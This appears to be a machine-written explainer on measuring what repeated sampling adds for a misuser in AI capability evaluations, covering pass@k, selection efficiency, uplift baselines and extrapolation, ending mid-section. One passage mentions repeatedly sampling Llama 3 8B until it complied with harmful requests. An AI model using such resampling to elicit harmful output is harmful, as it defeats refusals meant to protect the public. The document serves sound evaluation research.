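# Measuring what repeated sampling adds for a misuser who cannot tell which output is correct

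## What repeated sampling is, and why finding the correct output matters

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same question many times and collecting the answers. A model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, so a hundred answers will often include a correct one even when any single answer would probably be wrong. For years, programmers have used this method to generate many versions of a program, run each against tests, and keep one that passes.

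The technique matters for AI safety because developers and government institutes run capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, partly to find out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Such a misuser can also ask many times, but usually has no tests for checking the answers. If five answers in a hundred are right and the misuser can't tell which five, the hundred may be worth no more to them than one answer. Their value depends on how well the misuser can check answers and how many they can try out.

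### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads them out. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token. But according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for outside organisations that test models, outputs still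 vary, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests on its servers.

Someone who draws many samples benefits from variety, because only one sample has to be right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, reports that one of the smaller models did best at temperature 0.2 when it had a single attempt and at 0.8 when it had 100. Samples drawn at a higher temperature differ more from each other. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) varied the samples further by having AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, write half its programs in Python and half in C++, and by attaching random topic tags and difficulty ratings to each problem. A misuser can get a similar effect by rewording the question, so an evaluator who uses only one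 prompt and one low temperature may collect less varied samples than a real user would.

### A hundred answers, five of them correct

Take one question and 100 answers to it. Five are correct, and the person reading them cannot tell which.

*Single-attempt success*, usually written pass@1, is the chance that one sampled output is correct, averaged over the tasks in the test. For this one question, the estimate is 5%. *Any-of-k success*, written pass@k and sometimes called coverage, is the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. This pile contains a correct answer. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being correct, a fresh batch of 100 has about a 99.4% chance of containing at least one correct answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

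Pass@1 is an average, so it can hide large differences between problems. Chen and colleagues print three example problems on which a single Codex sample passes 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. The average is about 36%, which is not close to any of them. Drawing a hundred samples adds little on the first problem, which the model nearly always solves in one, but on the third it raises the chance of getting at least one correct program from 0.5% to about 39%. Repeated sampling multiplies the chance of success most on tasks the model rarely gets right.

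The *selector* is the person, program or rule that picks which of the k outputs to act on. A *selection signal* is any information, available before acting, that correlates with an output being correct, such as whether the program compiles, whether the same answer recurs across outputs, or whether a step agrees with a textbook. *Selected success* is the chance that the selector picks a correct output.

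A person who has the 100 answers but can't tell which are correct picks blindly and has a 5% chance of being right, the same as if they had asked once. If they know enough to rule out 80 wrong answers without losing any correct ones, five of the remaining 20 are right, so selected success is 25%. The *selection gap* is any-of-k success minus selected success. It is 95 percentage points for the blind picker, 75 for the person who can rule out 80 answers, and zero for someone who recognises a correct answer on sight.

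There is another way through the pile, which is to try the answers out. A *trial* means acting on an output in the world and seeing whether it worked. Someone with no signal who can afford ten trials has about a 42% chance that at least one of the ten succeeds, and working through the pile in random order they would need about 17 trials on average to reach the first correct answer. Seventeen guesses at how to open a locked file cost almost nothing. Seventeen attempts at a laboratory procedure might take a year, and a failed attempt may not even show that the answer was wrong, since the person may have carried out a correct one badly. (Many evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science among them, use "trial" for each repeated run of a model on a test item. No one acts on anything in that sense of the word.)

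### Why evaluators sample more than once

One reason to run a model several times on each question is that a single run gives a noisy estimate of how often it succeeds in one attempt. The International Network's guide therefore recommends several runs, with the number balanced against the budget. Repeating runs for this purpose requires no assumption about who will use the model.

The other reason is that a misuser may be persistent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's policy on severe risks, states that evaluations should approximate the full capability an adversary could extract from a model. It treats the result of any one-time effort to draw out a model's best performance as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how persistent a misuser might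 be. It sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level. The actor in it is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an episode counts as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Two weeks is enough time to ask a question several hundred times, unless the provider blocks the account first.

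An evaluator who samples once can badly understate what a user who samples many times ends up with. On the hardest of the three Codex problems, a single sample would almost certainly fail, and the evaluator would record that the model cannot do the task. But a user who drew 100 samples would have at least one working program among them nearly 40% of the time.

A correct output somewhere among 100 samples is of limited use to a misuser who can't tell which one it is. Reporting any-of-100 success as the threat assumes that the user can select perfectly or can try all 100 outputs, while reporting single-attempt success assumes that the user asks once or picks blindly. Most real selectors fall somewhere in between, though a misleading signal can make selection worse than chance. The International Network's guide says that, in general, scoring an item by pass@k, by majority vote or by the average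 over runs changes what the evaluation measures, and it tells evaluators to choose the method that fits what they intend to measure. In a misuse evaluation, that choice depends on who the misuser is and what they can check.

### Where the measures came from

The measures come from research on programming, where checking an answer is unusually easy. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turns pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. The system could compile candidate programs and run them on public test cases up to a fixed number of times, then had to submit one program, which also had to pass hidden tests. Taking the system's top translation of each line solved 25.6% of the tasks, and a budget of 100 compilations raised this to 44.7%. Part of that gain came from using compiler errors to work out which lines to change,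 not just from having more candidates.

Chen and colleagues credit that work with pass@k, but their paper made the measure widely known. They wrote 164 small programming problems, called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs code on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. A problem counted as solved if any sample passed all its tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

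The unit tests selected the sample, and the paper acknowledges that pass@k amounts to letting an "oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" choose the best one. The researchers therefore also looked at a case with no oracle, such as an autocomplete tool that has no tests to run and can show the programmer only one suggestion. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on self-contained functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when the unit tests picked from 100. It solved 44.5% when the researchers instead picked the sample with the highest mean log-probability, roughly the one whose tokens the model gave the highest probability on average. Anyone running the model could compute this measure, and it recovered about 7 of the 40 percentage points gained by using the unit tests. Picking by the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the mean could do slightly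 worse than picking at random.

Even the 77.5% is probably too high. Li and colleagues checked by hand a sample of their own model's HumanEval solutions that had passed the tests, and judged 30% of them wrong.

Li and colleagues' AlphaCode paper introduced a measure closer to the misuser's position. In a programming contest, a competitor sees the problem and an example test or two, then submits a program to a server that runs hidden tests. Each wrong submission is penalized, so the competitor can't try everything. Li and colleagues therefore defined n@k, the share of problems a system solves when it may draw k samples but submit only n of them, and mostly reported 10@k. Setting n equal to k gives pass@k, which they describe as an upper bound. They also required the system to choose its submissions using only information a competitor would have, which ruled out the hidden tests.

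AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests, which could still leave thousands. It ran the rest on extra inputs written by a second model, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. Starting with the largest group worked best, probably because correct programs agree with each other while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. With ten submissions per problem, the best version solved 21.0% of the validation problems when it generated a thousand samples for each and 34.2% when it generated a million.

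For misuse, the comparison with random selection is the more informative result. When the researchers chose the ten submissions at random, without filtering, drawing more samples did not raise the solve rate. Extra samples helped only when there was a way to select among them, and even with filtering and grouping, the solve rate remained well below pass@k. A misuser, like a contestant, loses something with each wrong attempt, but the contest supplies example tests with every problem, and a misuser may have nothing similar.

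### What uplift compares

*Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of success compared with what they could do without the model or method. Suppose that a correct answer is all the person with the 100 answers needs, and that they had a 3% chance of finding one by searching the web. If they pick blindly, the model's uplift is two percentage points, and repeated sampling gives them no uplift over asking once. If they can throw out 80 wrong answers, going from one answer to a hundred raises their chance of success by 20 points.

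Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio, dividing the performance of people working with the model by that of people working without it. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, although the second adds ten times as many successes. When the baseline is zero, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. Clymer and colleagues instead subtract the risk that exists without the assistant from the risk with it deployed. A difference is easier to compare with pass@1 and pass@k, which are also probabilities.

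Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that an uplift study compare at least three conditions: people with web search and other ordinary resources, the model alone, and people with the model. Pass@1 and pass@k are normally measured on the model alone. Only the third condition has a real person choosing among the model's answers.

Evaluators need to choose the baseline, usually web search, as carefully as the score. In its biological and chemical category, OpenAI's framework compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT's public release. OpenAI considers the risk from other developers' models separately, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares the model with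 the tools an actor already has, which today may include other AI models. The same model will generally show more uplift against the 2021 baseline than against the present one, so an uplift figure means little unless the evaluator states the baseline. The baseline should also allow the same number of trials, so if the person with the model gets ten, the person with only a search engine should get ten too.

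CSIS also compares each actor's starting point to a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as expertise, money, equipment or staff, so the same model adds different amounts for a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state. For repeated sampling, the starting resource that matters is the ability to check answers. A novice working alone may have a low baseline and no way to sort the answers. An expert can sort them quickly but might have solved the problem unaided, which leaves less room for uplift. A novice who can consult an expert has both a better way to pick out the right answer and a higher baseline. Repeated sampling adds most for somebody who could recognise the right answer but could not have produced it, and a list of actors that runs from "novice" to "expert" can easily miss that person.

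## What the measured numbers do and do not bound

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model answers a dangerous question correctly 5% of the time, and that a batch of 100 answers almost always contains a correct one. The people deciding what to do about the model want to know how often a misuser would act on a correct answer. That depends on how the misuser chooses, which the evaluator usually can't observe. But some limits on how often this happens follow from probability alone, and it helps to know them before debating how the misuser chooses.

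### Picking blindly

If a person draws k outputs and picks one by a rule unrelated to which outputs are correct, such as taking the first or rolling a die, their chance of success is the single-attempt success rate, p, regardless of k. Every output came from the same model answering the same question, so each has probability p of being correct. The person's chance of success is the sum, over all k outputs, of the chance of picking that output times p. The chances of picking add up to one, so the sum is p. At a 5% single-attempt rate, someone who picks blindly succeeds 5% of the time, whether they have 100 outputs or a million.

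The outputs don't have to be independent for this to hold, but the pick does have to be unrelated to correctness. That is a stricter condition than the person not knowing which output is right. Someone who knows no chemistry may still prefer the longest or most confident answer, and either preference could correlate with being right or with being wrong. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) studies selection when the selector must spend resources to get evidence. Before getting any, an ideal selector can still rank the outputs by how good each is likely to be, given the question and the outputs themselves. If they all rank equally, it does no better than p without evidence.

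### Several trials

If a person acts on m of the k outputs and has no signal about which are correct, any m outputs are as good as any other m, so the chance that at least one works is the any-of-m success rate. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, three trials give 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, even if the three are chosen from 100 outputs. This is why AlphaCode's solve rate stayed flat when its developers chose ten submissions at random from larger and larger sets of samples. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) also separates the number of outputs generated from the number used, in a formal setting where a system generates N responses and may return only some of them.

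The result assumes that the person learns nothing about the remaining outputs from a failed trial. If they can tell what went wrong, they can use that to choose the next output and can exceed the any-of-m rate.

If an actor cannot tell which output is correct, an evaluator needs to estimate how many outputs the actor could act on, and can mostly ignore how many the actor could generate.

The 14.3% also assumes that the model has the same 5% chance on every task. If it instead always solved one task in twenty and never solved the others, the average would still be 5%, but three trials would succeed no more often than one. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given average p, any spread in difficulty between tasks pulls any-of-k success below 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Putting an average p into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, not an estimate. Bay and Yearick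 also analysed published logs of a small Llama model that attempted 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. The model got about 27% of single attempts right, and at that rate the formula predicts at least one correct answer for practically every problem, but the measured share was 88%.

### The ceiling on any selector

Selected success can never exceed any-of-k success, whether the selector is a novice, a professor or another model, because a correct output can be picked only if at least one of the k outputs is correct. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, state the same bound, with equality when the selector always finds a correct output if there is one. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) gives an exact identity, in which selected success equals any-of-k success multiplied by the chance of picking correctly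 when a correct output is present.

Any-of-k success is at most k times p, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This holds whether or not the outputs are independent. At 5% and three outputs the ceiling is 15%, close to the true 14.3%. At 100 outputs it is 500%, which is uninformative, but the bound is useful when successes are very rare. If a model is right once in 100,000 attempts, even an expert who picks one output from 100 can be right at most 0.1% of the time. A formula in *BOND* (2024), a paper on training a model to imitate best-of-N selection, implies the same limit for each individual output. Picking the highest-scoring of N samples can make a given output at most N times as likely as in a single draw.

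At a 5% single-attempt rate, with independent attempts, the three results give:

| What the person can do with 100 outputs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Pick one, with no signal | 5% |
| Try three, with no signal | 14.3% |
| Recognise a correct output on sight | 99.4% |

The ceiling applies only to people who pick one output and use it unchanged. Someone who combines parts of several outputs, or works out the answer themselves while checking, can exceed it. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) warns that automated checkers may likewise score well because they solve the question better than the original model did.

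### What a measured selector bounds

Low any-of-k success is reassuring regardless of the misuser's skill at choosing, as long as the misuser draws no more than k samples and gets no better samples from the model than the evaluation did. High any-of-k success shows only that a correct output is probably among the samples. Bay and Yearick argue that coverage is useful only to someone who can certify a correct answer. One way to do that is to try an output in the world, which is often expensive.

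The single-attempt success rate is exactly the success rate of a misuser who picks an output blindly and can try only one. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound for a misuser who has some signal about which output is correct, because they can do better with a useful signal and worse with a misleading one.

The evaluator measures selected success by having a selector choose among the outputs and checking its choices against the answer key. The *gain from sampling* is selected success minus single-attempt success. If an evaluator's selector raises success from 5% to 8%, the gain is three percentage points for that selector. This is an upper bound on the misuser's gain only if the misuser's selector is no better on the same outputs. Otherwise, it is a lower bound on what a good selector could achieve, and an evaluator who has tried only a poor selector may mistake it for an upper bound.

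*ScaleDiag* (2026) tested models on giving the screen coordinates of an item in a graphical interface. Counting an item as correct if any of eight samples was correct raised average accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points over the model's default answer. The paper's selection rule, which picks the most central of the eight points, changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. The rule favours the largest cluster, but on items where the default answer was wrong and a sample was right, the correct point often appeared only once or twice among the eight. The rule's result would therefore understate what sampling adds for a person looking at the screen, who could often see at a glance which point was on the right button.

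A selector with better information can choose correct outputs more often from the same pool. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair tasks scored by hidden tests. They fixed a pool of eight candidate patches per task and had a model compare the patches in pairs. The pool contained at least one correct patch for 79.2% of tasks. The model chose a correct patch for 67.0% of tasks when it saw only the patches and the bug report, and for 69.6% when it could also look at the surrounding code. The increase is small, but a misuser with access to a textbook, a laboratory notebook or a knowledgeable friend may have the same kind of advantage over the evaluator's selector.

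The selection gap is the part of any-of-k success that the selector misses because it lacks a good enough signal of which output is correct. Suppose two models each have 5% single-attempt success and 8% selected success under the evaluator's selector, but any-of-100 success is 10% for the first and 90% for the second. They look equally safe on the measured selector, but a misuser who found a perfect way to check answers would go from 8% to 10% with the first model and from 8% to 90% with the second. A reassuring conclusion about the second model therefore depends almost entirely on misusers having no such check. This dependence grows with the gap, so a wide gap should not be read as a safety margin.

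### Selection efficiency

*Selection efficiency* is the gain a selector achieves divided by the gain a perfect selector would achieve on the same outputs:

(selected success − single-attempt success) ÷ (any-of-k success − single-attempt success)

Efficiency is zero for someone who picks blindly and one for a perfect selector. If a person has 100 answers, five of them correct, and can rule out 80 wrong ones, their chance of picking a correct answer rises from 5% to 25%. A perfect selector would reach 100%, so the person gains 20 of a possible 95 percentage points, an efficiency of 21%. When any-of-k success equals single-attempt success, there is nothing to gain and the ratio is undefined. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the same ratio "oracle-gap recovery".

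The published figures vary widely. In the table below, APPS is a set of programming problems. Each efficiency is calculated from the three success rates in its row. For the last two rows, the single-attempt rate is the average over the eight patches in the pool.

| Model, task and selector | k | Single attempt | Selected | Any of k | Efficiency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, introductory APPS problems, filter on example tests | 1,000 | 4.1% | 22.8% | 25.0% | 89% | Li and colleagues |
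| GPT-5.4 nano, software repair, model judges | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% | Sunkaraneni and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition mathematics, most common answer | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% | Bay and Yearick |
| Codex-S, HumanEval, highest mean log-probability | 100 | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 17% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-31B, software repair, shortest patch | 8 | 56.0% | 62.8% | 74.8% | 36% | Sunkaraneni and colleagues |
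| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, software repair, shortest patch | 8 | 53.8% | 29.4% | 76.6% | −107% | Sunkaraneni and colleagues |

The rows differ in task and in k, so they can't be used to rank the selectors, but they suggest that the share of the gain recovered depends heavily on the selection signal. Running a program on example tests recovered nearly all of the available gain on APPS, while the model's own confidence recovered about a sixth of the gain on HumanEval. The tests that score APPS are loose, however. Li and colleagues examined solutions that had passed them and judged 60% wrong.

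The last two rows use the same rule. Picking the shortest patch helped with Gemma's patches, but with Qwen's it lost more than a perfect selector would have gained. One plausible reason is that Qwen's shortest patches were often unfinished. The rule sounds harmless, and someone who couldn't run the tests couldn't have known that it was leading them to wrong patches. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also report that a more elaborate selector, judging by a panel of model calls, cut success from 80.5% to 73.0% on CommonGen, a task that involves writing text containing certain required concepts. They attribute the drop to the comparisons favouring something other than the presence of all the required concepts.

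Drawing more samples can make matters worse when the signal used to choose among them is misleading. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) derives an exact law for someone who always takes the highest-scoring output. As the number of samples grows, their success rate approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the top score. Suppose a novice picks the most confident-sounding answer, and the most confident-sounding tenth of answers are right only 2% of the time, against 5% overall. With 100 answers, the novice will almost certainly pick one from that tenth, so they succeed about 2% of the time, even though there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 100 answers is correct. The efficiency is about −3%. Partly reliable checks generally hit a ceiling of this kind, although *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that they behave much like perfect checks when the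 number of samples is small.

Voting can also make a misuser more certain of a wrong answer. Bay and Yearick prove that if a model's most common answer to a question is wrong but the model sometimes gives a correct one, the success rate of choosing the most common answer falls toward zero as samples accumulate, while any-of-k success rises toward one. Efficiency then approaches −p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. This limit is about −5% for a question the model gets right one time in twenty and −67% for one it gets right 40% of the time.

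Efficiency is sensitive to the baseline, especially when the possible gain is small. On the Gemma patches, the model judges solved 61.0% of tasks. Their efficiency was 27% measured against the average patch, which solved 56.0%, but −6% against the first patch Gemma produced for each task, which solved 61.8%. The pool average is the right baseline for comparison with a blind pick from that pool. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that efficiency rose from 24% to 40% when the judge could see the surrounding code. Those figures imply a baseline near 63%, but the researchers elsewhere give 66.4% for what seems to be the same pool. With that baseline, efficiency would have risen from about 5% to 25%. The extra information helped in either case, but evaluators should print the three success rates next to the ratio so that readers can recompute it.

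The number of tasks with both correct and incorrect samples is also worth reporting, because every selector scores the same on a task whose samples are all correct or all incorrect. For this reason, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selectors only on questions with mixed samples. In ScaleDiag's data, 23.1% of the combinations of model and item were mixed.

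### More likely to appear, no easier to recognise

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one output is correct. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a deliberately simple construction to prove that it does not necessarily make the correct output easier to identify.

Exactly one of M possible actions is bad. The selector knows this but doesn't know which one. The model proposes actions uniformly at random, regardless of which one is bad. Each proposal is good with probability 1 − 1/M, so the chance that k proposals include a good one is 1 − (1/M)ᵏ. With two actions, ten proposals include the good one 99.9% of the time.

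When comparing action 1 with action 2, a selector that beats a coin flip must choose action 2 more than half the time if action 1 is bad, and less than half the time if action 2 is bad. But the model's proposals follow the same distribution in both cases, so the selector chooses action 2 equally often in both and can't meet both requirements. A similar argument shows that a critic that looks at one action at a time and must never reject a good one can't screen out the bad action. Each action is good in some cases, so the critic can never reject it, even in the case where it is bad. Drawing more proposals doesn't help, because they carry no information about which case is real.

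Good actions are common in this construction. Correct answers to dangerous questions may be rare, but the argument works equally well in that case. If one action in twenty is correct and the model again chooses uniformly, single-attempt success is 5% and any-of-100 success is 99.4%. A selector with no outside information succeeds 5% of the time, averaged over the twenty equally likely possibilities for which action is correct. Rolling a twenty-sided die would give the same numbers, so a very high any-of-k figure is compatible with a model that has no information about the question beyond the list of options.

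The proposition shows only that nobody can infer a selector's success from any-of-k success alone. Samples from real models are often informative, because real models don't answer uniformly at random. In the mathematics logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, taking the most common answer raised success from 27% to 45%. A misuser can count identical answers without knowing any mathematics, at least when the answers are short enough to match. A safety argument that relies on the misuser being unable to tell which answers are more likely to be correct therefore needs evidence about the particular questions and people involved. Even a slight ability to tell may matter, since Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that repeated comparisons can turn a small edge over chance into a reliable choice, provided the errors in those comparisons are independent.

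Someone who can test a finished result may still be unable to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show this with a standard problem in computer science, finding switch settings that make a logic circuit output 1. A complete set of settings can be checked quickly by running the circuit, but deciding whether a partial set can be completed successfully is, in the worst case, as hard as solving the whole problem. A misuser following a long procedure may be in a similar position. They could recognise the finished product, but when the model offers eight versions of the third step, they may have to carry one through to the end to find out whether it was right, which uses up a trial.

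## Estimating success by any of k attempts

Any-of-k success caps what a selector can achieve, so an estimate that is too low gives false reassurance. Lucky guesses or careless grading may make the estimate too high.

The simplest method, used by Kulal and colleagues, is to draw k outputs for each task and report the share of tasks with at least one correct output. This estimate is right on average, but it can vary a lot between runs because each task contributes only a yes or a no.

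### Counting the correct outputs

Chen and colleagues reduce this noise by drawing more outputs than they need. They draw n outputs per task, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute for each task

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k outputs that contain no correct one, so the whole expression is the share of groups with at least one. The evaluator then averages the results over tasks. Suppose a model produces ten outputs for a task, two of them correct, and k is three. There are 120 ways to choose three outputs from ten, and 56 of them include only wrong outputs, so the estimate is 64/120, or 53%. Chen and colleagues used 200 outputs per task for values of k up to 100.

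The numbers of combinations become enormous at that size. A program can avoid computing them by multiplying the terms (1 − k/i) for every i from n − c + 1 to n and subtracting the product from one. In the example, (1 − 3/9) × (1 − 3/10) is 0.467, and subtracting this from one again gives 53%.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Any three of the ten outputs, chosen before grading, are all wrong with probability (1 − p)³, just as a fresh batch of three would be. This is true of each of the 120 groups, so the expected fraction of groups that are all wrong is also (1 − p)³. The overlap between groups affects how much the estimate varies, but not its average.

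Estimating p as c/n and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives too low a number on average for a single task. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, any-of-10 success is 65%, but an evaluator who draws ten outputs and uses this method will get 49% on average. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k.

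### Uneven difficulty

Putting the average solve rate across all tasks into the formula causes the opposite error, often a much larger one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model's average solve rate is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Using each problem's measured solve rate instead gives 61%.

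The model almost always fails on 44 of the 128 problems. Even if it always solved the other 84 within ten attempts, it would solve only about 66% of the set. Most of the extra attempts add nothing, because they are spent on problems that the model would have solved in one or two attempts or on problems where all ten fail.

Bay and Yearick showed that when tasks differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average p can overstate success but never understate it. The chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a convex function of p, so its average over tasks is at least as large as its value at the average p. An evaluator therefore has to compute any-of-k success for each task before averaging. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the same order for measuring whether all k attempts succeed.

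Switching to another model may not help a user who is stuck on a hard problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a correlation of 0.80 across problems between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a small model from Google.

Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. People sometimes call this correlation between attempts, which can be confusing, because nearly all of it came from the difficulty of the problem in the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed. Attempts would depend on each other in a stronger sense if they shared a conversation, since the model could see its earlier answers and repeat or correct them. The estimator doesn't apply to such attempts, so evaluators should start a new session for each attempt.

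### More attempts than the evaluator can sample

The estimator works only when k is no larger than n. An evaluator who can draw only 100 samples per task but is worried about a misuser who draws 10,000 has to extrapolate.

Extrapolation looks promising because any-of-k success often follows a smooth curve. Brown and colleagues (2024) sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem and found that the negative logarithm of average any-of-k success falls roughly as a power of k. When success is high, this quantity is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. If that share falls as k to the power −0.3, for instance, making ten times as many attempts halves it.

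On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than the average failure rate across a benchmark. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to tasks varying in difficulty. Consider a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks that a model solves 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. Ten attempts solve 25% of the tasks, mostly from the easiest group, a hundred solve 58%, and a thousand solve 88%. The average failure rate falls slowly because each tenfold increase in attempts solves nearly all the tasks left in one group but only some of those in the next.

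Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the curve follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the number of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p to the power b − 1 for p near zero. They also explain why the curve rose faster than any power law when other researchers repeatedly tried to get Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned to comply with harmful requests. Every request in that test succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the curve down.

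The shape of the curve at large k therefore depends on the tasks the model almost never solves, which an evaluator knows least about. A *beta-binomial fit* deals with this by assuming that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, which lies between zero and one and can take many shapes depending on its two parameters, α and β. The evaluator finds the parameters that make the observed counts of correct outputs most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted distribution. For illustration, α = 0.3 and β = 0.8 give an average success rate of 27%, the same as in the Llama example. The predicted any-of-10 success rate is 60%, close to the measured 61%, and the predictions for 100 and 1,000 attempts are about 80% and 90%.

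In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared this beta-binomial approach with two others on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests. They had 10,000 samples for each problem, so they could make predictions from a small part of the data and check them against the rest. The beta-binomial predictions were the most accurate. A method from the earlier paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the estimated success rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution, consistently underestimated success at large k. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of success and k did worst, and often predicted success rates above 100%.

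The comparison may understate how well power laws predict success, however. As the paper describes its regression, the logarithm of success rises in a straight line, so predicted success can exceed 100%, unlike under the law that Brown and colleagues reported. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also forecasts from fitted task difficulties, but its predictions of any-of-k success were no better than those from power-law fitting.

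Kazdan and colleagues also recommend spending more of the sampling budget on hard tasks. Their procedure finds the tasks with the fewest successes so far and samples the one with the fewest attempts. At large k, the difference between a 0.1% and a 0.01% success rate on a task matters a great deal, while the difference between 25% and 75% matters little. The procedure helped substantially in some simulations, but in their real datasets the researchers had trouble separating its benefit from that of the beta-binomial fit.

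### How far to trust a fit

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) shows that when k is much larger than n, the data support only a lower bound on any-of-k success. If a model never solved some of the tasks, the upper bound is close to 100%. A fitted curve may have a narrow margin of error, but that comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

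Suppose a model fails all 100 samples on each of 40 tasks, out of 100 tasks. If those 40 tasks are impossible for the model, its any-of-100,000 success rate can't exceed 60%. If it instead solves each of them once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is still a two-in-three chance of seeing the same 4,000 failures, but its any-of-100,000 success rate on those tasks would be almost 100%. No fitting method can distinguish these cases from the counts alone.

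This is a serious limitation because a safety claim depends on the upper bound. A fit can show that a model is probably more capable than direct measurements suggest, but it is much weaker evidence that a model will remain incapable at an untested value of k. Kazdan and colleagues could not test success rates below about one in 10,000, and they note that developers need predictions for k several orders of magnitude larger than theirs. They also assume that every attempt has the same fixed chance of success, which excludes a user who revises the question after seeing what went wrong.

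Even when k is no larger than n, the estimate is very uncertain when successes are rare. If a model fails a task 200 times out of 200, the estimator gives zero for any-of-100 success. But a model with a true success rate of 1.5% would produce 200 straight failures about 5% of the time, and its any-of-100 success would be 78%. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 on a single task with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need to see about 300,000 failures in a row.

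Standard margins of error can hide this because the textbook formula, a normal approximation, gives a margin of zero when there are no successes. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) discusses evidence that such intervals are unreliable on small benchmarks and describes Bayesian intervals, which remain informative after only a few trials. In Ye's simulations, a common method puts the observed rates into the formula and resamples the data, and its intervals were too narrow in 41 of 135 settings.

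The correct margin of error also depends on whether the claim covers only the tested tasks or a wider class that they represent. Ye cites a study of single-attempt success in which the usual pooled interval was about twice as wide as necessary for a fixed set of problems and about half as wide as necessary for new ones. Claims about misuse are nearly always about a wider class, since no one expects a misuser to ask exactly the questions in the test. Taking more samples per task does little to narrow the margin for that wider class. Bay and Yearick show that if two attempts at the same task have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating average single-attempt success, any number of attempts at that task gives no more information than 1/ρ independent attempts. At ρ = 0.1 the limit is ten independent attempts, so greater precision requires more tasks.

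### Milestones and expert help

When a model almost never completes a long task, evaluators may try to estimate its success rate from partial progress. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to do this in 2024, and *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both.

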